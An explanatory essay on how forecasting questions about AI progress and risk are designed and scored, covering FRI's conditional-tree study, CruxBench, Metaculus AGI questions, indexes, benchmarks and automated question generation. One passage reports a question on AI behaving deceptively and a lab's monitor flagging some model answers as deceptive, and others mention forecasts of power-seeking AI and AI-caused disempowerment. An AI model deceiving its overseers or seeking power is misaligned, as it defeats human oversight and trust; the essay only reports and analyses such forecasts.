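McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platform users did not write their questions to inform forecasts of extinction. People may want to know for its own sake whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, so that question's score of 0.00 percent does not make it a bad question. The study shows that people who try to find informative questions can do better than people who don't, which is useful to a funder but not very surprising.

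The comparison also relied on superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk. They put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, while the experts put it at 16.8 percent. The experts ranked the platform question about matching graduate students third out of 13, above most of the interview questions. Only four to six experts rated each question, so that ranking could be noise. FRI's parallel project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also found that concerned and sceptical participants had largely different top questions, but the same eight superforecasters took part in both.

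McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on individual ratings. No difference between two questions within a group was statistically significant, and there is little evidence that people can accurately make forecasts that are this long-range or that depend on other events. The raters also often gave probabilities that contradicted each other at first. For example, if an event has a 10 percent chance of happening and would bring a 5 percent risk of extinction, the overall risk must be at least 0.5 percent, so an estimate of 0.25 percent would be inconsistent.

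The work was also labor-intensive. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. For most purposes, the researchers recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, perhaps with help from language models.

### From changed beliefs to decisions

VOI depends on people predicting how they will change their own minds, and FRI has no test of whether those predictions are accurate. Two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold between the main survey in July 2023 and the tree survey in early 2024, which accounts for the rise in the group's average from 0.25 to 0.94 percent. The researchers suggest that intervening events or the exercise itself may have caused the change. On average, raters had expected a "yes" on the revenue question to multiply their estimates by only 2.5. FRI proposes surveying participants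 again as the 2030 questions resolve.

The two highest-rated questions also make poor early warnings, because either can resolve "yes" only after grave harm. A government that waited for AI to kill a million people would be acting too late. VOI contains no penalty for this. One of the more consistently rated questions was whether experts would judge an extinction-level pathogen feasible and cheap to make. It scored only 1.37 percent, but it could resolve "yes" before anyone was hurt.

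Changing a belief doesn't necessarily change a decision either. In decision analysis, where the idea of VOI originated, information is valuable if it might lead someone to choose differently. Suppose a minister would adopt the same safety rules at any risk above 1 percent. A question that might move the minister's estimate from 5 to 10 percent has a positive VOI in FRI's sense but wouldn't affect the choice of rules. One that might move it from 1.1 to 0.9 percent could, even though its VOI is much smaller. FRI's method helps find questions that bear on a belief, but someone still has to work out which beliefs would change a policy.

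### What has happened since

Nobody appears to have repeated the study. The closest later test, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), replaced raters' guesses with movements in a betting market. Eight AI models each wrote one question for each of 293 Polymarket markets. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the question's answer became known with its average in the 24 hours after. Questions by the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments and 0.129 for the largest movements, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight. Only three of the models did significantly better than random timing, and none of those three is now the newest.

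Small differences in wording could greatly change a question's score. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another model's question required a suspect to be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, but traders had already reacted by the time charges followed four days later, so the second question scored 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues caution that unrelated news can also move a price. Their method needs an active market that reacts within days, so it cannot show which questions would change beliefs about extinction by 2100.

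The answer to one of FRI's questions is probably already "yes". Superforecasters gave a 32 percent chance that a leading company's AI would behave deceptively by 2030, under any of three definitions, and said on average that this would roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk. The loosest definition requires only that a top lab publicly report deceptive behaviour by its own state-of-the-art system. In September 2024, a month after the study came out, OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged about 0.8 percent of a sample of answers from its o1-preview model as deceptive. The expert behind the question had imagined a deployed system doing something bad. The broad criteria made a "yes" more likely, but also made it weaker evidence of danger.

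FRI did not include that question among the four indicators it posted for public forecasting in August 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists those four with the ultimate question and the conditional questions linking them. Few people took part at first. In October 2024, the Metaculus question on power-seeking AI, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, had 12 forecasters, who predicted 70 percent. By January 2025, the lockout question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters, who put the chance at 7.9 percent. FRI's superforecasters had put it at 16 percent and its experts at 37 percent. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that such complex questions would be less fun to forecast.

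## AI questions on Metaculus, in expert panels and in automated question sets

Metaculus users are much keener to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The site has had two questions on this since 2020, and by October 2026 each had at least 1,800 forecasters. Both questions replace the vague term "AGI" with a list of tasks, so a clairvoyant could more or less answer them, but the lists have become outdated.

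### Two definitions of general AI

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) defined a "weakly general" system by four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has four harder criteria. Both questions require a single system to meet all four criteria, so a chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program would not qualify.

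| Question | Criterion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that pass as human | Disputed |
| Weak | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached, training data unknown |
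| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not shown |
| Stricter | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | Not shown |
| Stricter | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, using a robot body and human-readable instructions | Not shown |
| Stricter | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | Average reached |
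| Stricter | Solve 90% of the interview-level APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Labs rarely report it now |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four weak criteria as met, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. His count was generous on the Turing test and the SAT. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that non-expert judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. But Metaculus' moderators read the criterion as requiring well-informed judges, who can easily unmask a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids. The SAT criterion is hard to verify because AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it contains fewer than ten exams.

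Specialised programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, though with far more than 100 hours of play. A company that sells AI for office work has little reason to teach its model a game from 1984, and the question could stay open just because nobody tries.

The MMLU criterion may be impossible to meet honestly. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below the required 75 percent in that subject.

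Omitting such lists is no better. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, so nobody can check whether they were right.

### What the headline dates leave out

Metaculus publishes the community's median forecast as a single date. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The date has since moved both earlier and later.

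| When users forecast | Weak question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The weak question was still open in October 2026. The stricter question was also open in early December, with a median forecast of 15 April 2030.

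In early 2025, the Metaculus median for the weak question was December 2026. By June 2026 it was June 2028, 18 months later, even though AI had progressed very fast in the meantime. The remaining criteria probably had little to do with what AI companies were working on, but an official who watched only the date could easily have concluded that AI had stalled.

Treating 2030 as the time by which a government has to be ready would be a worse mistake. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast could come true while the Metaculus question stayed open for years, because such a system need not be able to build a model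 car.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only a few traders, put the chance at 76 percent that the system that settles the stricter question will not deserve to be called AGI. A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In October, Metaculus users put the middle half of their probability for the stricter question between March 2028 and October 2036.

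For most policymakers, the date AGI arrives matters less than what happens afterwards. Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI, including one on what share of Americans will have jobs. The median forecast is 39.7 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent today. A labour ministry would have good reason to care about this question, but only 28 people had made a forecast on it, compared with 1,900 for the date of AGI.

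### Indexes and conditional pairs

Metaculus has tried to make its questions more useful by combining them. Since early 2025 it has published indexes, each of which turns forecasts on a cluster of questions into a running score between −100 and 100. Metaculus says its AI Diffusion Index, for example, combines 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI.

Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* began at a workshop in November 2024. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. The group then cut the suggestions to eight questions. Participants started with what they wanted to know and worked out resolution criteria later, which reverses the usual order.

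Each question in an index has a weight. *Announcing Indexes* allows authors to base the weights on value of information, or to choose weights that are "completely 'vibes-based.'" The choice can decide the result. Imagine an index of three questions with weights of 5, 3 and 1, on which forecasters put the chance of a good outcome at 30, 60 and 90 percent. If a certain good outcome counts as 100, a certain bad one as −100 and even odds as 0, the questions score −40, 20 and 80:

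- With the weights: (5 × −40 + 3 × 20 + 1 × 80) / 9 ≈ −7
- With equal weights: (−40 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 20

The same forecasts can be read as showing a society that is slightly unprepared or one that is fairly well prepared, a weakness that Foretell's averages shared. The separate questions would be more useful to an official because they at least show where the problems are. The readiness forecasts should also be conditional on AGI arriving in 2030, because governments that expected it that soon might behave differently.

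Metaculus' other remedy is the conditional pair, a single fork of a conditional tree. A user picks an existing yes-or-no question as the "parent" and another as the "child", and forecasters answer the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. In an example from *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, will reach 5 percent of the market by March 2024. The child is whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, will fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Two people can agree on the probability of each question taken separately and still disagree about whether Bing's success would hurt Alphabet, and the conditional pair shows that disagreement. Only the forecast for the branch that happens can be scored.

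Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* encourages users to look for outcomes with an interesting, perhaps causal, relationship. However, the format does not guarantee that the relationship is causal, so a pair about a policy can mislead in the same way as the forecasts about mask mandates.

### Questions that resolve but no longer inform

A good indicator can become useless as AI improves, even if its wording stays the same. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025, the leading models solved only a few percent. A forecast that AI would pass 50 percent within a year would have been informative then. By October 2026, 755 Metaculus users were predicting the highest score before 2027, and the middle half of their probability lay between 94.4 and 98.3 percent. The question will resolve without argument, but nobody will change their plans based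 on whether the answer is 95 or 98. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* likewise expected 91 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by September 2026. Metaculus annulled another part of that question, on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Newer benchmarks don't stay informative for long, and they can be less precise than they look. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup. AGI Society notes that it scored 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. A question about whether AI will pass 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore resolve either way unless it specified the software. ARC Prize warns against taking a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

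The Remote Labor Index has kept more of its relevance. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The score can still rise, and a finance ministry can see why it matters if AI can do two-fifths of such projects. But completing freelance projects is different from doing a whole job, and people have to judge the quality of the work, so a forecast on the index depends partly on their standards. At this pace, this benchmark too may be close to its maximum score within a year or two.

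Specialists now also have trouble measuring AI capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) estimated AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. A computer can check the answers to those tasks, but much of AI research is hard to score, such as deciding which experiment to run. METR found that models were improving at this work too, but had no equally clear measure of the improvement.

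It is also unclear what a given time horizon would mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's figures to predict when AI would replace human programmers at a leading AI company, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they concluded that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers, which is much closer to what they want to know but much harder to observe. METR's best estimate in the autumn was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so a forecasting question with a threshold of 2 would end in a dispute.

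### Expert panels and the effects of policies

FRI, which ran the study of conditional trees, now surveys experts every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in 2025 and includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. FRI chooses questions to cover AI's capabilities, adoption and effects on society, so the topics do not depend on what volunteers find fun. Some questions resolve soon, which lets FRI identify the most accurate forecasters before the longer-term questions resolve.

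LEAP also has a way to score a question that would normally be too broad. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, each covering many fields, and asked the experts what share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that each one best matches reality. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose the rapid scenario. FRI can resolve the question by counting the votes. As with reciprocal scoring, though, this measures expert opinion, and the panel could be wrong about how much AI has changed the world.

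Neither kind of question tells an official what to do about AI. For that, Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 to ask for the risk twice and subtract:

Effect of a policy = risk without the policy − risk with the policy, if the government adopts it immediately

FRI applied this kind of comparison to biological weapons in a study published in July 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 1.5 percent if AI could match leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the median estimate fell to 0.4 percent. A government can weigh that reduction of 1.1 percentage points a year against the cost of the measures.

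Nobody can ever grade that 1.1 because, as with a conditional pair, only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Even that score would be nearly meaningless. If the government adopts the measures and a year passes without an epidemic, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.4 percent gets a Brier score of 0.00003, and one who said 1.5 percent gets 0.00045. Both scores look excellent, although the second forecaster thought the risk was almost four times as high. It would take centuries of similar years to show which forecaster was more accurate. Forecasters can still build a track record on narrower parts of the problem, such as whether screening firms will catch test orders for dangerous sequences, but someone has to judge how much success on those parts reduces the risk of an epidemic.

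### Automatically generated questions

Writing good questions by hand is slow, and FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has automated the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web and proposed 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added resolution criteria. A final group of agents rejected any question they did not rate "great" for both quality and clarity, or doubted an AI could resolve. Removing duplicates then left 1,499 questions.

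To test the questions' rigor, Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of them by hand. Three had no valid answer, and the study estimates a failure rate of 3.9 percent, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus. That difference is uncertain, because the range around the estimate, 1.1 to 8.4 percent, includes the Metaculus figure. The study's questions also all closed within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years and have more time to go wrong. The automatic resolver was right about 95 percent of the time, and stronger AI models made more accurate forecasts, as they should on a fair test.

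Bosse and colleagues also wanted the questions to be "consequential". They had a language model label the topics, which included court cases, the Gaza war and hurricanes, and took the labels as evidence that the questions addressed matters of real importance. But an important topic doesn't make a question consequential, since a question about the Gaza war may concern a detail that no diplomat would act on. Nobody asked decision-makers whether the answers would change their decisions, so the closest thing to a direct check came from outside forecasters, who rated 149 questions. They accepted 112 and dismissed 25, or 16.8 percent, as trivial or otherwise uninteresting.

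The omission is fair in a study meant to test AI forecasters. But it matters to anyone who hopes automation will close the gap between rigor and relevance, because automation has so far made only rigor easy to achieve. CruxBench came closer to measuring relevance by scoring AI-written questions on how far their answers moved a market, though this measures only relevance to traders' beliefs.

### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

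Some forecasters have long thought that useful questions are in short supply. Eli Lifland, who now works on the AI timelines discussed above, argued in *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting* (2021) that it is very hard to write questions on which a crowd's forecast will make a difference. When the consultancy Arb Research compiled a *Long list of AI questions* for the funder Open Philanthropy, it set aside some of the questions it considered most important because nobody could resolve them with reasonable effort. It admitted that this cutoff was fairly arbitrary, and thought fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus than Manifold, which tolerates looser wording.

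More recent critics doubt that forecasting deserves its funding. One objected that it is not enough to say forecasts have "informed" a policy or influenced people's careers, and that supporters assume the influence was good.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, agreed with much of this. He said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' rules for scaling up their models and had reached senior US national security officials, but that confidentiality kept most details private. FRI has mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge the value. That may be unavoidable, but others have little to examine, and the funders are judging work they had already decided was worth paying for.

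Rosenberg also conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. He listed "integrating conditional policy forecasts with actual decision-makers' needs" among the remaining problems. He thinks such forecasts are often the most helpful kind and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. He expects AI to make forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, so that an official could ask the exact question at hand and supply confidential documents. Officials would then not have to settle for the questions a platform hosts, but the answers would be no easier to check.

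His best public example is about choosing what to measure. In FRI's existential-risk tournament, forecasters predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon reach their ceilings, and the results suggested that progress on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later cited the tournament when it offered grants for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says FRI was told that the forecasts had influenced the decision to offer them.
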